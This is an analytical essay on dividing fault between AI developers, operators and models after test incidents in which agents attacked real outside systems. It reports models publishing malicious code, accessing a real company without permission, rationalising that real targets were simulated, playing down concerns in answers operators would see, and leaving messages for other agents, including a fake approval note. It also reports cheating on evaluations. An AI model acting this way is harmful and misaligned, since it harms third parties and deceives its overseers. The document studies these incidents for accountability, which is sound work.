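Seven harmful runs in 481 million is one in 69 million. Among the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed, it is one in 1.3 million. The six runs from the first search are one in 23,500 of the transcripts it covered. None of these figures measures how readily Claude attacks strangers when it has the opportunity, because most of the copies never had one. The relevant total is the number of runs exposed to the dangerous conditions, which here were roughly a hacking task, an open network that the instructions said was closed, no list of permitted targets,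 and no filters. The chance of harm in a run is approximately

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(harm | exposure),

if harm without exposure is negligible.

This split helps assign fault because the operator largely controls the first term, while the second describes how the model behaves once the operator's precautions have failed. Seven harmful runs in 481 million could mean that only 35 runs were exposed and the model did harm in 20% of them, about as often as Mythos 5 in the AISI tests, or that 7,000 were exposed and it did harm in 0.1%. A developer that quoted "one in 69 million" as evidence of a safe model would mostly be reporting how rarely the dangerous conditions arose.

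The total also depends on how narrowly one defines exposure. An impossible task may be much more dangerous than a difficult one, and if so, runs with a solvable task belong in a separate group. Anthropic says it does not know how often conditions such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation occur in ordinary use, so nobody can yet turn these test results into a rate for customers.

The number of harmful runs is also uncertain, because a search can miss some. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. These four may also have been easier to spot than most, since an earlier automated search had already found three of them. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed harm that a copy did inside a closed company network.

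Milder misconduct is easier to count, and it can help to show what an operator should have expected. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The runs that led to its incident began four days later. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it was a warning that models would not always follow the rules of such exercises.

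### Why copies are not independent trials

The confidence intervals above assume that the runs are independent, like separate throws of the same die. That assumption is reasonable for reruns from a fixed context with fresh random draws. It is less safe for a fleet, whose copies may share a faulty prompt, a strange web page or a bad server without the investigator knowing.

A shared trigger can make a fleet look safe until many copies do harm at once. Suppose a model attacks only when it reads a certain notice, and the notice appears on a popular website one day in a thousand. An investigator who checked a million runs from the month before the notice appeared might find no attacks. On the day it appeared, every copy that read it would attack. The million runs contain only about 30 days' worth of evidence about this danger.

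The usual correction is to reduce the sample size. If runs come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 14 independent runs, and the interval around 21% would widen from 11–35% to about 7–47%. Anthropic makes a similar point about asking copies follow-up questions. It says that drawing more answers at the same points in a transcript would add little precision, because those answers are highly correlated.

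Copies also share the flaws that training gave them, so their agreement is poor evidence that they were right. All four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's incident mistook the same real company for the fictional target. This is weak evidence that the situation was misleading, because copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. The same mistake by four different models, or four people, would be better evidence.

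Copies can also affect one another. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and other things it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that mentions a fake bot message left for the next AI agent to read. The message said the malicious code already had approval. Opus 4.7 may have come across similar traces, since the suspicious accounts in the real company's system had names such as "ctf@example.com".

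This kind of contact can greatly raise the number of harmful runs. Suppose a copy working alone attacks 3% of the time, but a copy that finds traces of an earlier attack does so 50% of the time. On average, 43 isolated runs would produce 1.3 attacks. If the copies ran one after another and each found whatever earlier ones had left, the average would be about 10. The nine harmful runs of Mythos 5 are therefore compatible with a model that attacks 21% of the time by itself, and also with one that rarely starts an attack but often attacks after finding traces of an earlier one.

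The variety of misconduct in the nine runs suggests that imitation was not the main cause, since a copy can guess a password without another's example. An investigator could check by sorting the runs by time and noting which copies had opened something left by another. Runs that began before any copy had left such a trace, or in which the copy never found one, would show how often the model starts an attack unprompted.

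Fault divides differently if the copies influenced each other. The model is still at fault for following an invitation to attack, but the operator shares the fault because it decided to run many copies at once on the same open internet, where each could read the others' posts. Running each copy in a sealed environment would have prevented this influence without changing the model.

### Comparing operators and configurations

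The model is the more likely cause if it does harm under many different operators, but if it does harm under only one, that operator's choices may be the cause.

Two operators, Anthropic and AISI, have reported serious attacks by Mythos 5 on the real internet. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, but AISI does not list a false statement like this among the causes of its incident. This suggests that Mythos 5 can carry out such attacks without being misled in that way. But both operators set hacking tasks, switched off the filters and did not tell the model to leave outside systems alone, so the comparison is little evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave for an operator who did none of these things. Anthropic has also not published the number of Mythos 5 runs exposed to the open network, so nobody can compare the two operators' attack rates.

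With more operators, the main danger is that they use the model for different work. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Harmful runs at a security firm | Harmful runs at a software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Ordinary tasks | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All tasks | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

The security firm's overall rate is more than twice as high, even though its rate for each kind of task is only half as high. Its overall rate is higher because it mostly does dangerous work. Comparing similar cases solves this problem if the investigator knows which differences matter and the logs record them.

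Careful operators may also look worse because they notice more. An operator without the monitoring that alerted AISI might have had the same runs and reported no incidents. Investigators should search every operator's transcripts with the same method instead of relying on operators' own reports. The developer can often do this for its whole fleet, but an operator normally sees only its own runs unless a court orders the developer to hand over a sample of the others.

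An experiment avoids these problems by setting the configuration at random. *Propensity Inference*, an April 2026 AISI study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one, a workplace assistant could hide a message that recommended discontinuing it. In another, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert about AI. Across more than 600,000 runs, the researchers independently varied 12 factors, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether its goal conflicted with people's, whether a human would review its actions, and whether its instructions encouraged it to act independently.

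They analysed the results with logistic regression. If p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each F is the setting of one factor and each c is its effect. When the researchers pooled several models and environments, they gave every pair its own baseline, b. This keeps a generally dangerous environment, or a generally badly behaved model, from distorting the estimated effect of an instruction. In a real fleet, each combination of model and operator could have its own baseline in the same way. But without random assignment, the estimates would still be wrong if operators tended to add a certain instruction when they expected trouble.

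The largest effects came from stated goals, conflicts between the model's goals and people's, instructions to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. The summary of AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* gives a factor of roughly 1.5 each for stated goals and goal conflicts. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, and a rate of 21% to about 28%.

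Operators write most of these instructions, so the study supports the view that an operator's wording can matter. But the effects are averages over many models, mostly in simulated office work, and they varied substantially between models, so an operator's warning might work on one model and have little effect on another. The equation also treats the factors as acting separately, so it could miss a combination of instructions that is much more dangerous than its parts.

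Järviniemi and colleagues' first environments produced almost no misbehaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. This can bias comparisons, and the same problem applies to incidents. Suppose someone adjusts a scenario in which the model faces replacement until it misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop may only mean that the adjustments had produced a version in which the model misbehaved unusually often with the threat present. The researchers reduced this bias by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

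Investigating operators because they had incidents selects unusual cases in the same way. Suppose 50 operators each make 20 runs with a true rate of harm of 5%, so each has one harmful run on average. The chance that at least one operator has four or more harmful runs is 55%. If that operator then rewrites its instructions, its next 20 runs will probably include fewer harmful ones even if the rewrite did nothing. To judge whether the old instructions were at fault, an investigator needs new runs with both the old and the new instructions.

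### From the fleet to a single run

Even perfect fleet statistics would not show what happened in a particular run, because every run belongs to many groups with different rates. The run that attacked the software maintainer was one of 122 AISI runs, 8% of which contained unsanctioned actions. It was also one of 43 runs by Mythos 5, where the rate was 21%. The rate would also differ among runs with the same prompt, or among runs where the copy had tried permitted methods and failed. Statisticians call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem.

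A narrower comparison group of runs resembles the incident more closely but contains fewer runs. The narrowest group contains only the incident itself, so its rate of harm is 100% and doesn't help explain what happened. Rerunning the model from the incident's transcript adds runs to a very narrow group, though usually in a simulated environment. Fleet records come from real use, but their circumstances only partly match the incident's. If reruns and fleet records give similar rates, the investigator can be more confident in both.

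A rate is also a poor substitute for the record of what a copy did. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack at a point where only 5.5% of reruns backed off. Someone who had lost the end of the transcript and relied on this rate would have confidently concluded that the model continued the attack.

A single incident may also have an unusual cause. A model with a bad record might do harm on one occasion because a stranger planted instructions in a web page or a faulty server corrupted its output. Taken at face value, the AISI counts give a probability of necessity of at least 0.94 for the choice of Mythos 5 over the other six models, but this is an average over its nine harmful runs. The probability could be as low as 0.46 in one run if it were 1 in the other eight.

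If the transcript is missing, investigators may have to use fleet rates to work out which model was responsible. Suppose an outside system was damaged during a test, and the cause must be either one run of Mythos 5 or one run of another model. If their rates of causing such damage are 21% and 1.3%, and both runs had the same opportunity, there is a 94% chance that Mythos 5 did it. If there were 40 runs of the other model instead of one, the chance falls to about 29%. Because the result depends on how many copies of each model were running as well as on their rates, an operator who kept no transcripts should at least be able to produce that count.

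## The model's own account and its internal activity

Investigators want to know something like the model's state of mind, because who is at fault depends partly on whether a harmful act came from an honest mistake or from disregard of the evidence. If Mythos 5 published its package because the prompt and its surroundings gave it good reason to think the internet was fake, most of the fault lies with whoever created that impression. More of the fault lies with the model, and so with its developer, if it had good reason to think the internet was real and went ahead anyway.

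Investigators can look for an honest mistake without deciding whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. If a model attacks because of an honest mistake, fresh copies with no task to finish should interpret the evidence in much the same way, and the model should stop once it has the correct information. Investigators can check these predictions against the reasoning in the transcript, copies' answers to questions, and the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

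### Anthropic's change of view

In its first report, on 30 July 2026, Anthropic largely took the models' reasoning at face value. It wrote that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called this belief arguably reasonable because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish the package, whatever the model believed.

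AISI was more cautious when it disclosed its own incident five days later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as saying they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone, and that it had done so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now described the two alignment problems as biased reasoning and recklessness, and defined recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this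 could lead to harm.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning. A person who badly wants a conclusion can reach it sincerely, and perhaps a model can do something similar. If so, whether the belief was reasonable matters more than whether it was sincere.

### Reasoning written during the run

A model's written reasoning influences what it does next but may leave out other influences on the act. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such studies. Some found that reasoning models give more faithful accounts than other models, but others found that unfaithful reasoning is common in natural settings. Faithfulness seems to depend on the model, the task and the chain of reasoning.

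In the edited reruns, starting the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real stopped every copy from attacking. But signs of real servers changed only what Mythos 5 wrote, not how often it attacked. The sentence "this is a simulation" is therefore much better evidence of why the internal model attacked than of why Mythos 5 did.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly labelled only about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

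The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. The original also had a legitimate reason to doubt that its surroundings were real, because its operator had told it that it had no internet access. If this put the odds at 50 to 1 in favor of a simulation, a security certificate five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation would reduce them to 10 to 1, and a sensible model would still conclude that it was in a simulation.

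But two more independent signs of the same strength would put the odds at 2.5 to 1 in favor of the real internet, and Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs in total. The signs might not have been independent, since a good replica of the internet would fake all of them. That objection gets weaker as the replica has to include more of the world, such as working payment processors and security vendors that install new packages.

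The internal model is a fairer comparison because it was reasoning about this question when it saw the evidence. Its fresh copies classified 66% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This gap is smaller than the one for Mythos 5 but still substantial, so the lack of a direct question probably explains only part of the Mythos 5 gap.

Investigators also need to be sure that the model itself wrote the reasoning in the transcript, because some systems record only a summary written by a second model. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their simulated replications with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue, as did the original incident transcript. The researchers think the summarising model was refusing to summarise the material. Someone unaware of this possibility might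 conclude that the agent had objected to the attack and then carried it out.

### Questions put to copies

Investigators can also cut the transcript at some point, insert a question from a human, and have a copy of the model answer it. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

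The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic interprets this as the model playing down its concerns when communicating with people, but notes that the effect is not large. The word "private" may also suggest that the questioner expects a confession. A control question with another harmless label would help separate the two explanations.

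Sometimes a copy conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the copy withdrew the concession and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. One copy had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real and had said it would not take the step if it was. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. A careful agent would not publish malicious code if there were even a 5% chance that the registry was real, so the original estimate counts against the model whether or not it was sincere.

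Leading questions can produce admissions as well as denials. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and every copy conceded that it had no authorisation. This shows that the model could work out the right answer when prompted, but not that the original copy knew it was trespassing. Opus 4.7's earlier answers fit its behaviour fairly well, since it said that the company was real but probably part of the exercise, and most copies stopped when they saw a notice denying access.

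### When answers and actions disagree

In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 often attacked even though, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people and was out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues used the edited compaction summaries to measure both whether the model attacked and what it said about the attack. On average, the summaries needed about four edits before the model was more likely than not to say that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It kept attacking even with all 16 edits. Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though less consistently.

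The gap between the model's answers and its actions shows that correcting its stated view would not have been enough to stop it. The gap doesn't prove that the original copy knowingly attacked a real person, because the original incident had none of the four edits. With the unedited facts, the model tended to deny that the attack would hurt anyone, so its answers mostly agreed with its actions.

The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A question about harm also makes the model consider harm, which it may not do while working. In AISI's 100 invented scenarios, only 40% of the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked contained explicit reasoning about undesirable real-world consequences. Failing to think about the victim is a different fault from recognising the danger and continuing, and the model seems capable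 of both.

The model's arguments are easier to judge than its sincerity. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of invalid justification that models gave for saying the maintainer was simulated, and found 14 of them in Mythos 5's answers.

| Mythos 5's argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a settings file for Claude | 90% | Many human developers use Claude |
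| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| The project matches the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model found it by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | The date was correct |
| Independent sources agree with each other | 1% | Consistency is evidence of a real world |

The researchers found invalid justifications only for the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer really was human, so invalid arguments were always more likely to support the wrong answer. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, which is better evidence of bias because it makes a simple lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

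The timing supports the same conclusion. The researchers questioned the model after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid justifications. Opus 5, reviewing only the tool calls and results, judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one. A simulator invented the tool results and a language model graded them, but Anthropic found a similar decline in the real transcript.

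### Whether a copy can testify

When someone asks a later copy about the earlier run, it reads the transcript and samples an answer from its policy, without any memory of the run. But because it has the same weights and reads the same text, it recomputes nearly the same activations the original had at each point. It is therefore in almost the same position as the original would have been if someone had interrupted it to ask the question.

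Compaction leaves a copy questioned near the end of Mythos 5's run with only a summary of its early decisions, so its account of them is second-hand. After the second compaction in that run, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40%, which shows how much an answer can depend on what a summary leaves out.

Even an interrupted original might not be able to report why it acted, because its explanation could come from reading its own transcript, as an outsider's would. Anthropic asked nine models whether the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript was biased, at the point in the transcript just after the model committed to its plan. Mythos 5 answered yes about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 nearly always did, although neither had taken part in the incident. Those two models were judging the text, and Mythos 5 may have been doing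 the same.

A copy's answers can be checked against what copies do. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal model wrote that it would not proceed if it were certain its target was real. In the edited reruns, copies that began from that premise always backed off, so these answers seem to describe the policy well. But in 210 of the 225 answers the model continued anyway, usually because it either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed its scope. Its statements about what it would do if it knew the target was real were more reliable than its judgement of whether the target was real.

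### Readings of activations

A model's activations might reveal doubts that it never writes down. Anthropic used two tools to read these activations. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

In 234 actions of the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although there was no mention of that possibility in the surrounding text. In one case, the model described a simulated checkout page, while the autoencoder described a real one. The template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared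 with 8.2% in similar text.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive, partly because the autoencoder can produce made-up explanations. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the tool gives the same signal when the surroundings are simulated. If that rate were also 19%, the 44 signals would provide no evidence. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since it might only mean that a page worked as expected.

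The evidence that the models were knowingly making excuses is weaker still. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text.

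For the internal model, 10 of the 210 answers in which it continued had such a signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 of the 225 answers, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signal even if it were equally common in both groups.

Even a perfect reading of the model's internal activity would show only that the model represented the possibility that its target was real. To show that the model ignored this possibility, investigators would need an experiment, such as strengthening the "real" signal inside a copy and checking whether the copy then stopped.

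### How much weight to give the model's words

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about reruns and activations, which are sensitive to details of the method. This ranking is surprising, because the company had just withdrawn a conclusion based on what its models wrote. Researchers' experience interpreting a model's account doesn't make the account true. Anthropic also says reruns are especially useful for studying biased reasoning because they don't rely on the model's account of itself.

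The ranking makes more sense for working out what happened than for excusing it. The model's reasoning shows which plan it was following and what it had noticed, which may be impossible to tell from its commands alone. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning, though they see no clear way to verify it.

A spontaneous remark that counts against the model's plan deserves more weight in judging fault than an excuse does, because the model's known bias is towards continuing with the plan. Mythos 5's early remark that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack is strong evidence that it understood the stakes. An admission in reply to a leading question deserves less weight than a spontaneous remark, since language models often agree with the questioner.

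A model's excuse should count only if changing the belief it cites changes what the model does. Opus 4.7's claim that it thought it had permission largely passes this test, which strengthens the case for blaming the operator, which never listed the permitted targets. Mythos 5's claim that the world was simulated mostly fails, because copies avoided uploading the package by the original route only when told bluntly that the server was real.

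## Dividing fault when several factors were each necessary

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the evidence counts against both the model and its operator, Anthropic. The model attacked a real company without checking that it had permission, and Anthropic's prompt did not say which systems the model could attack. The rerun results do not directly show each side's share of the fault.

### Why the Opus 4.7 figures add up to more than 1

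The table gives the probability of necessity for three factors, using the rates that Anthropic measured on the Opus 4.7 transcript.

| Factor | Rate with the factor | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% | 1 |
| No banner on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% | At least 0.67 |
| Opus 4.7 in place of Mythos 5.1 | About 83% | About 18% | At least 0.78 |

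The last row comes from a separate experiment, which counted the copies that went ahead in a single turn. The other two rows count the copies that acted on the company's site.

The three figures add up to at least 2.45. The open network was also necessary, since the model could not have reached the company without it, and including it raises the total to at least 3.45. The total can exceed 1 because each figure estimates the share of attacks that one change would have prevented by itself, and several changes can each prevent the same attack. Of 100 copies, 69 acted on the site. The note would have stopped all 69, including the 46 or more that the banner would have stopped.

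The inherited disorder phenylketonuria is a well-known example from medicine. It damages a child's brain only if the child has the faulty genes and also eats a normal amount of protein. Either normal genes or a special diet would prevent the damage. Each factor therefore accounts for 100% of the damage, and the two percentages should not be added together.

The total can also be too small. When an instruction and a file were each enough to make an agent delete records, each has a probability of necessity of 0, so the total is 0 even though the agent deleted the records.

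The individual figures also depend on how we define the harm. If we leave out copies that only read pages or data, the missing banner's probability of necessity is at least 0.90 instead of 0.67.

### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a finer measure in 2004, building on the Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is

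1 / (k + 1).

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter was decisive, but if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result had been 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern's measure works well for the deleted records, where the instruction and the file each get 1/2 instead of 0. It does not help with Opus 4.7, because when any one of the changes would have stopped a copy, every factor gets a degree of 1. The measure shows how close a factor came to being decisive, and several factors can be fully decisive at once.

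They also defined a degree of blame, which accounts for what a party knew. It is the party's average degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

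An operator's degree of blame depends on how likely it thought an attack was. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid using the open internet in this way, and explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. If blame is judged by that belief, AISI's degree of blame is low. It is higher if the cheating AISI had already found in its cyber evaluations should have made it think an attack was more likely. The dispute would be about which probability to use in the formula.

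### Shapley values

Shapley values produce shares that add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than separately. For an incident, the rate of harm replaces the winnings and the factors replace the members.

The investigator first chooses a safe reference setting for every factor, such as a better model or a clearer prompt. Let v(S) be the rate of harm when the factors in the set S have the settings they had in the incident and all the others have their reference settings. The investigator then switches the factors to their incident settings one at a time and records how much each switch raises the rate. The order matters, so a factor's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

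φ(i) = average of [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where S is the set of factors that come before i in each order.

The rates in the following example are invented.

| | Prompt lists the permitted systems | Prompt has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 20% |
| Model in the incident | 10% | 70% |

Switching the model first raises the rate from 2% to 10%, a gain of 8 points. Switching it second, after removing the list, raises the rate from 20% to 70%, a gain of 50 points. The model's Shapley value is the average of the two, 29 points. Removing the list adds 18 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 39 points.

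The two values add up to 68 points, the difference between the safest combination and the one in the incident. The model's share is 43% and the missing list's is 57%. By contrast, their probabilities of necessity are at least 0.71 and 0.86.

The bad model alone adds 8 points and the missing list alone adds 18. The other 42 points appear only when the two are combined. To make the shares add up to the total, Shapley's method follows a convention and gives half of those 42 points to each. An equal split is reasonable if we know nothing else about the two parties, but in a dispute over fault we usually know much more, such as who was warned.

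The shares also depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose we use a worse one, which attacks 8% of the time with the list and 60% without it. The values become 6 points for the model in the incident and 56 for the missing list, so the model's share falls from 43% to 10% even though its behavior hasn't changed.

Dividing the factors more finely also changes the result. AISI names four contributing factors in its incident: the agent's persistence, a hard task that a faulty prompt sometimes made harder, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of an instruction. If all four had been strictly necessary, each would get a quarter of the fault, and AISI's three would total 75%. An operator that described the same three failings as one factor, "the test set-up", would get 50%. Equal division is a poor way to settle disputes because it penalises an operator for describing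 its mistakes in detail.

### The experiment that is missing

To calculate Shapley values for the Opus 4.7 incident, investigators would need to run both Opus 4.7 and a comparator such as Mythos 5.1, each with and without the edit. All the runs would need the same starting point, length and grader. Anthropic reported results for its edits only on the model from each incident, and swapped models only on unedited transcripts, so there is no rate for Mythos 5.1 with the banner or the note in place.

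The mismatch between the two experiments is an even bigger problem. With two factors, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between the rate with only the bad model and the rate with only the bad context. In the invented example, these rates are 10% and 20%, so the Shapley values are also 10 points apart. For Opus 4.7 and the banner, the rates are 23% (Opus 4.7 with the banner) and about 18% (Mythos 5.1 without it). Because the 18% comes from the single-turn experiment, these rates don't reliably show that the model deserves slightly more of the fault. If Mythos 5.1 had acted on the site in 30% of runs by the other measure, the missing banner would deserve more of it.

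A full experiment varying the model, the banner and the operator's note would have eight combinations. Anthropic reported results for three of them on a single measure. Judging by its percentages, it seems to have run 48 copies per combination. At that number, testing all eight would take 384 reruns, which is small compared with the rest of its investigation.

Järviniemi and colleagues came closest to such a design when they ran ten models with varying numbers of clarifications in the compaction summary. Their results allow a Shapley calculation with real data for two of the models. Mythos 5 attacked almost every time, whether the summary had none of the clarifications or all 16, and Opus 5.5 never attacked. With Opus 5.5 as the comparator, Mythos 5 gets all 100 points and the missing clarifications get none.

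However, the result changes if the missing factor is the "DO NOT ATTACK" section that the team added after the 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 attacked in 12% of runs with that section. If we assume that Opus 5.5 would still never have attacked, the model's value is 56 points and the missing section's is 44. An operator's share could therefore be nothing or nearly half, depending on which text we think it should have supplied. The team also kept the developers' filters off and the attack already under way at the start of every run, so these runs can't be used to calculate a share for the decision to turn the filters off or to open the network.

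### Which omissions count

Most of the factors in these incidents are things that were missing: a note, a banner, a sealed network, or training in respecting boundaries. An investigator can use reruns to measure the effect of any missing thing they think to add, even if nobody was at fault for its absence.

Anthropic's figures lead to an absurd result if we treat every absence alike. Only the attacked company could have displayed the missing banner, and only the operator could have written the missing note. The rate was 69% with neither, 23% with the banner and 0% with the note, and presumably it would be 0% with both. The Shapley value is 23 points for the missing banner and 46 for the missing note, so the company would bear a third of the fault for the attack on itself.

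The company had no duty to put up a banner, but that judgement does not come from the reruns. Once we leave the company out, we attribute all 69 points to the operator's missing note.

Fault for the lack of a sealed network is harder to assign. The agreement between Anthropic and Irregular would presumably show which of them had to check the connection. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, which should make the duty clearer next time.

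In the AISI case, the operator, AISI, left out an instruction partly because it expected trained models not to need one. The developer, Anthropic, had released Mythos 5 without the boundary exercises that might have justified that expectation. If operators are entitled to assume that a model will leave strangers alone, the gap in training matters most. The missing instruction and network controls matter most if operators have to assume that it might not, as AISI now recommends. Reruns could not show which assumption an operator was entitled to make in July 2026.

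AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to add the missing safeguard. In its defence, it says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in testing advanced models.

Courts do not always accept common practice as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugboats did not routinely carry such radios, but the appeals court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

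Duties also explain why two incidents with similar causes can differ in fault. The error in Anthropic's test software kept the early version of Opus 4.6 from abandoning its task, and the model tried to give up seven more times. The open network and the model's willingness to attack were probably both necessary there, as they were for Opus 4.7. But an operator that gives an agent a way to stop has a duty to make sure it works. Anthropic is less concerned about this model's conduct than about the others', largely because the model kept trying to give up, although it never questioned whether it was authorised.

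### How the parties described their own fault

Neither Anthropic nor AISI has put a percentage on its share of the fault. Anthropic named an error in the outermost layer of "a third-party evaluation environment" as the "proximate cause" and put the model's misalignment second.

"Proximate cause" is an awkward term here. In law, it means a cause closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability, and in that sense Anthropic was placing blame first on the environment Irregular had built. If Anthropic meant the cause nearest in time, that was the model's decision to attack, which came hours after the run began on a misconfigured network. Still, most of Anthropic's assessment is about the model's failings, including the company's own mistake in training, so it was not trying to shift all the blame.

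Irregular has said much less. It told Axios, for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency, but it did not say who was at fault.

AISI wrote that its design choices and configurations "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, but also that the agent fundamentally acted to complete its task. In the but-for sense, "enabled" is equivalent to "caused" here, though it sounds weaker, because a closed network would have prevented every attack on an outside party.

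In its comments on the AISI incident, Anthropic put more weight on how the test was set up. On the day AISI disclosed the incident, Anthropic told Axios that it showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely. In August, Anthropic contrasted the misconfiguration in its own incidents with AISI's deliberate decision to give the model internet access. This contrast does not obviously favour Anthropic, because an undetected misconfiguration means that nobody checked, while a deliberate decision can be a reasonable risk taken for a good purpose. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a real attacker.

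Nobody making these statements had to convince an opposing party. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately say whether any affected parties were considering legal action.

### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

In much of the United States, juries divide fault under a rule called comparative fault, assigning each responsible party a percentage so that the total is 100. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, lists two main considerations for setting these percentages. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk or indifference to it. The second is how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm.

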